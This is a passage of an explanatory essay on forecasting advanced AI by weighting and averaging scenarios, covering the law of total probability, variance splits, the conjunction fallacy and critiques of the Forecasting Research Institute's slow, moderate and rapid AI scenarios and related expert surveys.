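# Weighting and averaging scenarios to forecast advanced AI

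## The averaging rule and what it assumes

In scenario weighting, a forecaster describes several ways the future could go, gives each a probability, estimates how likely some outcome would be in each, and averages the estimates, weighting each by its scenario's probability. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026), by Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, describes how staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have combined scenarios for the American economy this way. Several prominent forecasts of advanced AI since 2020 have the same structure.

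The method appeals to people forecasting AI because the scenarios differ so much. In one, AI systems take over most scientific research within a few years. In another, they improve steadily, but businesses take decades to adopt them. In a third, progress stalls because chips, power or money run short. A newcomer who finds all three believable, and has no good way to choose between them, may well want to give each a weight and average them.

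Probability theory proves that the averaging rule is correct for some kinds of scenario. The proof requires four premises, but forecasters often apply the rule when one or more of these premises are false.

### The rule

A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go, which a forecaster uses as a condition for forecasting other things. The forecaster's *credence* in a scenario is their degree of belief that it will come about, expressed as a probability. Each scenario has a *component forecast*, which is the probability distribution for the outcome of interest given that scenario. The term also covers a distribution that a single model produces. A *weight* is the number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a component forecast before averaging, and it need not be a probability. A *mixture* is the weighted average of several distributions, with weights that sum to 1.

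Write E for an event, such as AI reaching some milestone by 2030, and S₁ to Sₙ for the scenarios. P(E | S₁) means the probability of E given that S₁ happens. If the weight on each scenario is its probability, then

P(E) = w₁ P(E | S₁) + w₂ P(E | S₂) + … + wₙ P(E | Sₙ)

This is the law of total probability. If exactly one scenario must happen, E can only happen together with one of them, so the probability of E is the sum of the probabilities that E happens with each scenario. The probability that E and S₁ both happen is the probability of S₁ times the probability of E given S₁, and likewise for the other scenarios. The same rule works for a whole distribution, such as one for economic growth, by taking the weighted average of the component distributions at every possible value.

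Here is an invented example. All the numbers in the table are made up.

| Scenario | Weight | Probability of the milestone by 2030 | Mean annual growth (%) | Standard deviation of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 3 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 |

For the milestone, the sum is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.16 + 0.15 + 0.015 = 0.325. Nearly half of that comes from the fast scenario, even though the forecaster thinks that scenario probably won't happen. The result is therefore sensitive to the fast scenario's weight. Moving 0.1 of weight from slow to fast raises the probability of the milestone from 0.325 to 0.40.

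### Spread within and between scenarios

The growth columns of the table show what averaging does to uncertainty. The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean, and the variance is its square. The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the three means, 3.7 percent. Its variance has two parts:

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation in scenario i, and μ is the overall mean. The left-hand sum is the spread within scenarios, meaning the doubt that would remain if someone revealed which scenario was coming. In the example it is 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25, about 2.4. The right-hand sum is the spread between scenarios, which comes from their means lying apart, and it is about 4.8. The total is 7.2, so two thirds of the uncertainty about growth is uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

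This split can be lopsided, as it was in a 1980 forecast of the price of oil. A 43-person working group at Stanford University ran ten economic models under each of twelve scenarios. Its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, in which the models averaged about $39 a barrel for 1986, with an implied 90 percent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) weighted all twelve scenarios, giving 0.32 to the reference scenario and 0.08 or 0.04 to each of the others. The resulting mixture had a mean of $46 and a variance of 895. Of that variance, 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from the error expected in any single model's prediction.

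Most of the 354 comes from one scenario. Draper gave a weight of 0.04 to a future in which demand barely responds to prices and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, suddenly loses production capacity. The models averaged $121 a barrel in that scenario, which alone accounts for more than three fifths of the spread between scenarios. The weighting helped by widening the range a great deal, and Draper argues that decision-makers who had seen the wider range would have hedged more. But the range widened mostly upwards, and the mixture still gave a probability of less than 1 percent to a price as low as the one that occurred.

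The mean of a mixture can also be an unlikely outcome. In the invented example, the mean of 3.7 percent is an ordinary outcome of the middle scenario. But if the forecaster drops that scenario and rescales the other weights to 0.4 for fast and 0.6 for slow, the mean becomes 4.4 percent, which is typical of neither remaining scenario. If growth follows a bell curve in each scenario, the probability that it lands within half a percentage point of 4.4 percent is under 3 percent, while the probability that it lands within half a percentage point of 2 percent is about 42 percent.

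Summarising the mixture by its mean and variance does not solve this problem. A single bell curve with the same mean and variance would put about 11 percent of its probability in that nearly empty stretch around 4.4. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn to predict what happens next, also points out that one bell curve can match both figures without showing whether the spread comes from one uncertain future or several separate ones. A forecaster who publishes only "3.7 percent, give or take 2.7" leaves out most of the information the scenarios were meant to provide.

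The split can also test whether a person's forecasts are consistent. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6, 47.4 and 14.0 percent. For some outcomes, respondents also gave a full range twice, once overall and once for the rapid scenario alone. The researchers could then calculate what each person's answers implied about the other two scenarios combined.

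Sometimes there was no possible answer. Suppose someone gives the rapid scenario 20 percent and thinks growth there has a variance of 9. That scenario alone adds 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to the overall variance. If the person's overall forecast has a variance of 1, the other scenarios would need a negative variance, which is impossible. Between 11 and 21 percent of the economists' distributions failed this way, depending on the question and the date. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the failures may come from the curves they fitted to people's answers. Still, the check tests only whether each person's own numbers are consistent, and these were professional economists.

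For the distributions that passed, the team calculated the share of the variance that lay between scenarios. It was only 5.2 percent, against about 40 percent for the oil forecasts, according to the announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The economists disagreed much more about what a given level of AI would do to the economy than about which level would arrive. If so, refining the scenario weights would do little to narrow the forecast. The figure may be somewhat low because the calculation merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so any difference between those two counts as variance within it.

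### Four premises

Averaging over scenarios is a theorem, and so gives the right answer without further argument, when:

1. No two of the scenarios can both happen.
2. Together the scenarios cover everything that could happen.
3. Each component forecast is sound. It gives the right probability for the outcome, on the evidence available, supposing that its scenario comes about.
4. The weights are the probabilities of the scenarios.

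A list that meets the first two conditions is a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of its scenarios must happen. It is easy to mistake an overlapping list for a partition. Suppose the fast scenario is "AI writes most new software by 2028" and the middle one is "robots work in most warehouses by 2030". Both could happen, and the sum would count those futures twice. The weights can add up to 1 even if the list is not a partition. If the scenarios' probabilities sum to 1 and two of them overlap, the list must leave out some futures.

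Gaps in the set of scenarios cause a different problem. If a tenth of the probability belongs to futures that fit none of the three scenarios, and the listed weights shrink in proportion, the scenarios in the table contribute about 0.29 to the probability of the milestone. The total could be anywhere from 0.29 to 0.39, depending on how likely the milestone is in the remaining futures.

Errors in the component forecasts may partly cancel if some are too high and others too low. But if all three forecasts rest on the same mistaken input and each is 0.1 too high, the mixture is also 0.1 too high, and adding a fourth forecast with the same flaw will not reduce the error.

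The averaging rule requires the weights to be the probabilities of the scenarios, but many weights in use are not probabilities. A forecaster who has no idea how likely the scenarios are might weight them equally, which in the example gives 0.38 instead of 0.325. That average is the probability of the milestone only if the scenarios are equally likely.

Adrian and colleagues strictly distinguish weights from probabilities. Their method chooses weights so that a set of central-bank scenarios matches an outside forecast as closely as possible. They identify one special case in which these weights are the probabilities of the scenarios' assumptions. In that case, the same model produces every scenario and the outside forecast, and the assumptions form a partition. Otherwise they write "weights" rather than "probabilities". *Predictive Concordance for Parameter Optimisation and Mixture Synthesis*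 (2026) uses the same formula but treats "mixture weights" and "scenario probabilities" as interchangeable. Adrian and colleagues' usage is better because readers will take "probability 0.3" as a statement about how likely the scenario is, and a weight chosen to fit another forecast does not support such a statement.

### Judging a forecast after the event

The law of total probability guarantees that a forecast is consistent with the beliefs that went into it, but if those beliefs are unreasonable, the forecast can be too. Testing whether forecasts are good requires comparing them with outcomes, and there are two standard ways to do this.

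*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a probability of 30 percent to each of a hundred events and about thirty happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level; if sixty happen, the forecaster's probabilities were much too low. A single event can't settle the matter, since a 30 percent event may or may not happen. Calibration is hard to check for AI forecasts because too few of them have known outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists this lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

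Calibration is also an easy standard to meet. If thirty of a hundred events happen, a forecaster who gave each of the hundred a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but did not help predict which thirty would happen.

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, and higher is better. It rewards forecasts that are informative as well as honest. (Many statisticians, including Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the sign and treat the score as a penalty.) In the invented example, the forecast gave AI a probability of 0.325 of reaching the milestone by 2030. If AI reaches it by then, the forecast scores ln 0.325, or −1.12. If not, the forecast scores ln 0.675, or −0.39, because it gave that outcome a probability of 0.675.

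Exaggeration lowers a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.325 and reports it has an expected score of −0.63. Reporting 0.8 instead lowers the expected score to −1.16, and reporting 0.1 lowers it to −0.82. Waghmare and Ziegel call a score strictly proper when reporting exactly what one believes gives a better expected score than any other report. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero scores minus infinity if it happens.

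The logarithmic score also gives a reason to average that does not depend on the four premises. A mixture always gives an outcome at least w times the probability that any one component gave it, where w is that component's weight. The mixture's score can therefore fall below a component's by at most ln(1/w), which is 1.61 for a weight of 0.2. If the milestone arrives, the fast scenario's own forecast of 0.8 scores −0.22 and the mixture scores −1.12, a loss of 0.90. In exchange for this limited loss, averaging protects a forecaster against relying on a single wrong forecast, but it does not help if all the components are bad.

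### Events, models and opinions

The theorem behind the averaging formula applies only to weights on events. People also use the formula to weight models and other people's opinions, which makes those results look equally well founded.

Draper's oil calculation assigns weights to both an event and a set of economic models. "OPEC loses production capacity" is an event that either happens or doesn't, so a person can have a credence in it. Draper also gave each of the ten models a weight of 0.1, but 0.1 is not obviously the probability of anything. The closest interpretation is the probability that a given model is the correct one, but all ten may be incorrect. Some statistical methods treat "this model is true" as an event and calculate its probability from data. Others choose weights purely by how well the combined models predict.

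Averaging opinions is even further from the theorem. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012) describes the usual set-up, in which a decision-maker who does not want to add a personal judgement asks several experts for probabilities and takes a weighted average, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool. The experts' answers are not a partition, because one expert saying 0.8 does not exclude another saying 0.3.

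Averaging well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and two experts each run an independent test that is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the event happens. An expert whose test is positive gives a probability of 0.8, which is well calibrated. If both tests are positive, the average is also 0.8, but this is too low because two independent positive results are stronger evidence than one. Both tests are right in 64 percent of cases and both are wrong in 4 percent, so when both are positive the event happens 94 percent of the time. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that this problem is general. It also reports that when individual forecasters are overconfident, as people often are, averaging widens the range and can improve calibration. Whether to average opinions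 is therefore an empirical question about the people involved, and there are several ways to do it.

Surveys that use scenarios can average over people as well as over scenarios. Karger and colleagues do both when they measure disagreement, and they say that they did not build the pooled distribution to be well calibrated. Their headline results use medians, the middle answer in the group, and medians do not obey the law of total probability. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in labour productivity to 2030 is 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.5 percent under moderate and 3.2 percent under rapid. Weighting these by the economists' average probabilities gives 2.4 percent, but their median overall forecast is 2.0 percent. This gap can arise even if every economist was consistent, because the law applies to one person's probabilities and means, and each median may come from a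 different person.

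## When a scenario is an event that can have a probability

The averaging rule needs a probability for each scenario, so each scenario has to be an event, meaning something that will clearly either happen or not. Many AI scenarios are stories, such as *AI 2027*, which narrates a few years of AI development almost month by month. Such a story technically has a probability, because it will either come true in every detail or not, but that probability is close to zero however well the writer understands the subject.

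This follows from how probabilities combine. For any two details A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Since P(B | A) can't exceed 1, adding B to the story can't raise its probability and almost always lowers it. If each detail has a 90 percent chance of being right, given that everything before it was right, a story with twenty details has a 12 percent chance of coming true, and one with fifty has about a 0.5 percent chance.

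People often think the longer story is more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable, but 85 percent chose it.

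Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem because each subject saw only one statement and so couldn't read it as excluding the other. The 115 subjects, most of them professional analysts, were at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answers (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

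The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, and a reason makes an event easier to believe. Scenario writers routinely supply reasons, and each one makes the story more convincing but less probable. A forecaster who weights stories by how believable they feel will tend to favour the best-told one. If three detailed stories have weights that add up to 1, those weights can't be the stories' probabilities, because the stories cover almost none of what could happen.

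### Three repairs

One fix is to keep a few measurable conditions and drop the rest of the story. "By the end of 2030, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours" is an event with a sensible probability, and in 2031 people could check whether it happened. Adding a harder threshold, such as nearly all jobs that take five days, lets a forecaster partition the future into three ranges: below both thresholds, between them, and above both. But each range contains very different futures, some with capable robots and some without, and its component forecast has to average over all of them. More measures make the ranges more specific but multiply their number. Five measures with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, far more than anyone will make forecasts for.

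Alternatively, a forecaster can keep the full descriptions and sort every possible future by which description it resembles most. Apart from ties, three descriptions then partition the possibilities into three groups, which can have substantial probabilities. But each weight now belongs to a whole group, including futures that look little like its description. The groups at the extremes are open-ended, so if the slowest description includes some progress, complete stagnation still counts as "slow". Somebody also has to judge resemblance, and two careful judges may disagree about a future with brilliant software and clumsy robots.

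A forecaster can also leave a scenario unweighted and treat it purely as an assumption, as many climate researchers do with emissions scenarios. A labour ministry can learn a lot by asking what would happen to unemployment insurance if AI took over most office work, without deciding how likely that is. But the ministry can't get an overall forecast this way, because averaging scenarios requires weights.

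A scenario's weight and its component forecast have to refer to the same event. If the weight is the probability that the future will be closest to the slow description, but the component forecast assumes the future will go exactly as that description says, their product isn't the probability of any event.

### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that surveys experts and skilled forecasters, has used elements of all three repairs. Its researchers wrote three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. They used these scenarios in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people every month, and in the March 2026 study by Karger and colleagues.

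| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid improvements, as in solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
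| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than people | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios cover AI's capabilities but not its adoption. AI counts as having a capability only if it costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable.

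Each of these columns is improbable if all its conditions must hold. The full descriptions cover five areas: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. If moderate progress had a 47 percent chance in each area, and the areas were independent, the chance of moderate progress in all five would be 0.47⁵, or about 2 percent. Progress in one area usually comes with progress in others, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 47 percent. The institute therefore asks which scenario will be the best overall match.

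Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts whom the team contacted completed it. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the team reweighted their answers to correct for this. The average probabilities, in percent, were:

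| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6 | 47.4 | 14.0 |
| AI experts | 38.1 | 45.9 | 16.1 |
| Superforecasters | 45.0 | 42.4 | 12.6 |
| General public | 40.8 | 41.0 | 18.1 |

The groups' forecasts are similar overall, but individual forecasts within each group differ. The middle half of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability between 17 and 60 percent.

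### What the percentages measure

A dispute over what such percentages mean had started before the study came out. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) criticised how the institute had used the three scenarios in the panel's opening survey. The institute had announced that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance of the slow one. Bouchard pointed out that respondents had to choose among three options, with nothing below slow, even though the slow scenario already describes AI that is "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly what people can across all kinds of tasks. The panel had estimated which description would match best, but the announcement presented the answers as the chance that the description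 would come true.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, replied under the post in a personal capacity. Murphy agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", but defended the three options, arguing that a world with less progress than the slow scenario is still closest to that scenario and that more options would have lengthened an already long survey. Murphy added that, contrary to Bouchard, some respondents thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

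Murphy is right that a best-match question logically covers stagnation. Bouchard also worries that people who see a demanding scenario labelled "slow" will raise their expectations, which is a psychological question that logic doesn't settle. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute as a warning. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when the institute asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples such as being struck by lightning. Murphy thought this showed how hard it is to measure very small probabilities, rather than a general effect of wording. Testing whether the label "slow" matters would require giving different people different versions of the question.

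Six days after the original post, Bouchard added a more damaging objection. The panel (LEAP) was asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so panelists were forecasting vote shares rather than the probability of each scenario. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may well think the candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning.

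Two panelists who both answer 22 percent for rapid can have very different beliefs about AI. Suppose one is certain that the vote will split 30, 48 and 22, and so gives rapid no chance of coming top. The other thinks there is a 22 percent chance that AI will advance so far that everybody votes for rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. That panelist gives rapid a 22 percent chance of coming top.

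If people report the average vote share they expect a scenario to get, their answer is still a probability, namely that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose that scenario. But the question didn't specify whether to give the average or the median, so people may report something else. Bouchard imagines someone who sees a 51 percent chance of an unmistakable AI takeoff and a 49 percent chance of no meaningful progress. That person's average share for the rapid scenario is 51 percent, while the median is 100 percent.

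By early December 2025, according to Bouchard, the institute had accepted the point and rewritten its report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits much of this to another critic, who writes under the name titotal.

Karger and colleagues instead asked for the probability that each scenario would be "the most commonly selected option among the panel of experts" at the end of 2030. Each of these outcomes is an event, and barring a tie exactly one of them will happen, so the three weights are probabilities. The survey opened in October 2025, before Bouchard's post, so the criticism probably didn't prompt the new wording. The team did show respondents the panel's earlier vote shares (29.8, 47.9 and 22.3 percent) without converting them into probabilities. The economists' average for moderate, 47.4 percent, is very close to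 the panel's share, but their averages for slow and rapid are far from the panel's, so they can't simply have copied the shares.

Karger and colleagues still describe the probabilities inconsistently in their public summary. They sometimes say that a scenario will "most closely match" the world and sometimes that economists give the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance of "materializing". Readers will take the second wording to mean a 14 percent chance that AI will do the things in the rapid column, which is a stronger claim than the economists made.

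A similar mistake affects the economic forecasts. The weights are the probabilities that each scenario wins the vote, but the economic questions asked for forecasts "assuming", for example, "the slow AI progress scenario". An economist could reasonably take this to mean the world in the description, and so leave out both stagnation and far more powerful AI. Leaving out the more powerful AI matters more. Economists' median forecast for annual growth to 2030 under rapid progress is 3.3 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the rapid category's probability belongs to futures with AI well beyond the description and 10 percent growth. The forecast for the whole category should then be 4.6 percent, which raises the overall forecast by about 0.2 percentage points.

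### A coherence check

If the weights and the component forecasts are consistent, the weighted average of those forecasts should be close to the overall forecast that the same people made directly. The table applies the economists' average weights to their median forecasts. All figures are percentages. Labour-force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025.

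| Economists' median forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Direct overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025 to 2030 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Annual growth, 2045 to 2050 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Participation, 2050 | 59.2 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 57.6 | 58.3 |
| Wealth share of richest tenth, 2050 | 73.1 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

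In most rows, the weighted average of the scenario forecasts is close to the direct forecast. The largest gap is for participation in 2050, where the weighted average is 0.386 × 59.2 + 0.474 × 57.0 + 0.140 × 55.0 = 57.6 and the direct forecast is 58.3. At today's population, that gap of 0.7 points is about 1.9 million people. The gap is still less than half the effect of the team's reweighting, which moved the direct forecast from 60.0 to 58.3.

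As with the productivity medians, a gap like this doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent. Here are three invented economists, each of whom obeys the averaging rule exactly:

| | Probability of rapid | Participation if not rapid | Participation if rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | 60 | 58 | 59.8 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 60 | 50 | 59.0 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 58 | 40 | 45.4 |

Their average probability of rapid progress is 0.3, and their median forecasts are 60 without it and 50 with it. Combining these gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57.0, but their median overall forecast is 59.0. Cleo's high probability of rapid progress raises the average probability, but her low overall forecast doesn't change the median.

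Medians can also create a gap within one person's forecasts. Suppose an economist sees a 14 percent chance that participation falls to around 40 percent and otherwise expects about 59 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points in each case. The mean of that forecast is 56.3 percent, but its median is 58.4. A small chance of a very bad outcome pulls the mean down in proportion to how bad it is, but barely moves the median. The real economists' forecasts under rapid progress also skew downward. Their typical range for 2050 is 45.5 to 61.0 percent, which extends further below the median of 55.0 than above it.

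Agreement between group figures is also weak evidence that individuals were consistent, partly because the team had already removed some who weren't. A person's overall forecast, whether a median or a mean, has to lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. The team asked people who broke this rule to reconsider and dropped those who didn't fix the problem, which left 60 of the 69 economists for participation in 2050. The overall median had been 58.8 before these changes, so they made little difference.

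That test is easy to pass. Someone with scenario forecasts of 59.2, 57.0 and 55.0 would pass with any overall forecast from 55.0 to 59.2, whatever weights they gave the scenarios. Karger and colleagues also compared each person's overall forecast with the weighted average of their scenario forecasts, which would reveal a mismatch. But by the rule in their appendix, they flagged a response only if the gap was more than five times the overall forecast. For an economist who expects participation of 58.3 percent, the gap would have to exceed 291 percentage points, which is impossible because participation can't go above 100 percent.

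The check for impossible negative variances is much stricter. A table in the appendix lists failure rates of 6 to 16 percent for economists, depending on the question, which is somewhat lower than in the main text, but the general public's rate reaches 42 percent on one question. People who answer a survey like this without training often give weights, component forecasts and overall forecasts that can't all be right.

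### What economists disagree about

Karger and colleagues split the variance of economists' forecasts into parts within and between scenarios. They also split it by person, to separate each economist's own uncertainty from disagreement among economists. The table gives each part's share of the total variance, in percent.

| Source of variance | Growth, 2025 to 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
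| Economists' own uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 78.7 | 56.7 |
| Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario | 16.1 | 39.7 |
| Economists' own uncertainty about which scenario | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| Disagreement about which scenario | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth is about fifty times as large as disagreement about which level will arrive. The team presents this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters mostly agree on the economics and disagree about the AI.

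Simple arithmetic shows why the last row is so small. Suppose economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario typically differ from the average by 0.1, and rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts then differ from the average by about 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points for this reason, which adds 0.01 to the variance. The total variance is about 2.2, so the share is less than half a percent. Disagreement about which scenario will arrive can add much to the variance only if people think the scenarios have very different consequences. In an example the team invented, two forecasters expect growth of 8 and 6 percent under rapid progress and about 2 percent otherwise, and 89 percent of the variance lies between scenarios.

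The result also depends on economists meaning the same thing by "rapid". Under rapid progress, about a quarter of them expect growth of at least 5 percent, and this group's median forecast for participation in 2050 is 46.6 percent, compared with 58.0 percent for the others. The two groups may disagree about how labour markets respond to very capable AI. Or some economists may be picturing AI that only just meets the definition of rapid progress, while others picture far more capable AI. In that case they disagree about capabilities, and the calculation wrongly counts this as disagreement about how labour markets respond.

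Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because the written explanations suggest that people read the scenarios in broadly similar ways. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But the explanations are weaker evidence of how far past the rapid description people were imagining than of how they understood its wording. How far they imagined could vary widely, because the rapid category includes every outcome that matches its description best, with no upper limit.

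### The panel's updates in 2026

In February 2026 the institute put a shorter version of the study's survey to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's economists gave a median probability of 25 percent to slow progress and 20 percent to rapid progress, compared with 40 and 10 percent among the study's economists. The difference may partly reflect who answered, since the two groups were made up of different people. Their economic forecasts hardly differed. The median forecast for growth to 2030 under rapid progress was 3.0 percent in the panel and 3.3 percent in the study. Weighting the study's forecasts for participation in 2050 by the panel's medians, rescaled to add up to 1, lowers the average only from 57.6 to 57.2, because the forecasts for the different scenarios are close together.

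Expectations continued to rise in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey wave from April and May that repeated a summer 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

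The same wave included a question about AGI that avoids the problem with vote shares. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. Its definition requires, among other thresholds, that the system outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panelists' vote only decides whether the event has happened, and the respondent's number is a probability. The median expert gave 80 percent and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

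Meanwhile, AI was reaching some of the thresholds in the 2030 scenarios. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks, in hours of human expert work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When the spring wave opened in April, the best model could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

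The slow scenario's threshold is lower in one respect, because AI has to handle only about half of freelance software jobs, though these take a person eight hours. By late 2026 AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so they had very probably passed this threshold. In the slow scenario AI also rarely finds new solutions to difficult research problems, but by then it had solved several famous ones in mathematics.

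Robots may arrive more slowly. In December 2025 Bouchard noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect household robots that can do various chores until mid-2032, although even the slow scenario has robots loading dishwashers in some homes by 2030. If software stays far ahead of robotics, the experts who vote at the end of 2030 may see research that fits the rapid scenario and robots that fit the slow one. Anyone who gives the scenarios probabilities today is therefore also forecasting which of the two those experts will think matters more.

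## How the list of scenarios is chosen and how the list changes the weights

Karger and colleagues asked economists to divide probability among three scenarios for AI progress, and on average the economists gave the rapid scenario 14 percent. With four scenarios, the average would probably have been different, even if the economists had held the same beliefs about AI. People lean towards spreading probability evenly across the options they are given, so whoever writes the list partly decides the weights. Most writers of AI scenarios choose them more for being useful for planning or different from one another than for being likely.

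### Building a list

The simplest way to choose scenarios is to combine two uncertain drivers. A planner might ask whether AI progress will be fast or gradual, and whether one developer or several will lead. Two answers to each question give four boxes, and the planner writes a story for each. If both questions have definite cut-offs, the boxes form a partition. But as with capability thresholds, each box still contains very different futures, some with a war or a recession and some without.

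Planners who want more drivers often use *morphological analysis*. They list the parameters that matter, give each a few possible values, write out every combination and strike out those that make no sense. They usually check pairs of values for contradictions, because nine yes-or-no parameters have 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. The list loses probability only if they strike out a combination that could happen, since contradictory combinations have zero probability.

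A third method is *scenario discovery*, which Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). An analyst runs a simulation model hundreds or thousands of times with different inputs and marks the runs that end in some outcome of interest, such as a policy costing too much. An algorithm then searches for simple ranges of inputs that contain many of the marked runs, and each set of ranges becomes a scenario. A scenario's *coverage* is the share of all marked runs that fall inside it, and its *density* is the share of runs inside it that are marked.

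Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs end in mass unemployment, and 60 of those are among the 80 runs in which AI is cheap and retraining is slow. That region has a coverage of 60 percent (60 of the 100) and a density of 75 percent (60 of the 80). It contains 8 percent of all the runs, but that is its probability only if the analyst drew the inputs from a distribution that represents real beliefs about them. Analysts often spread the inputs evenly over wide ranges instead, to see what the model can do. Widening one of those ranges would change the 8 percent even with no new evidence about unemployment.

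### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has described how it built its AI scenarios. The team began with 25 parameters that could change major policy decisions. It kept nine that were as causally independent as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have a binding agreement restricting the most powerful models.

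Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explains four of the rules it used. Applying only those four mechanically would leave 210.

One rule excludes any future in which the American and Chinese governments race for AI supremacy but AI has not automated AI research. CFG argues that governments wouldn't make AI such a priority without that automation. This argument is at least a judgement about likelihood, but the rule gives zero probability to a future that would be surprising but not impossible.

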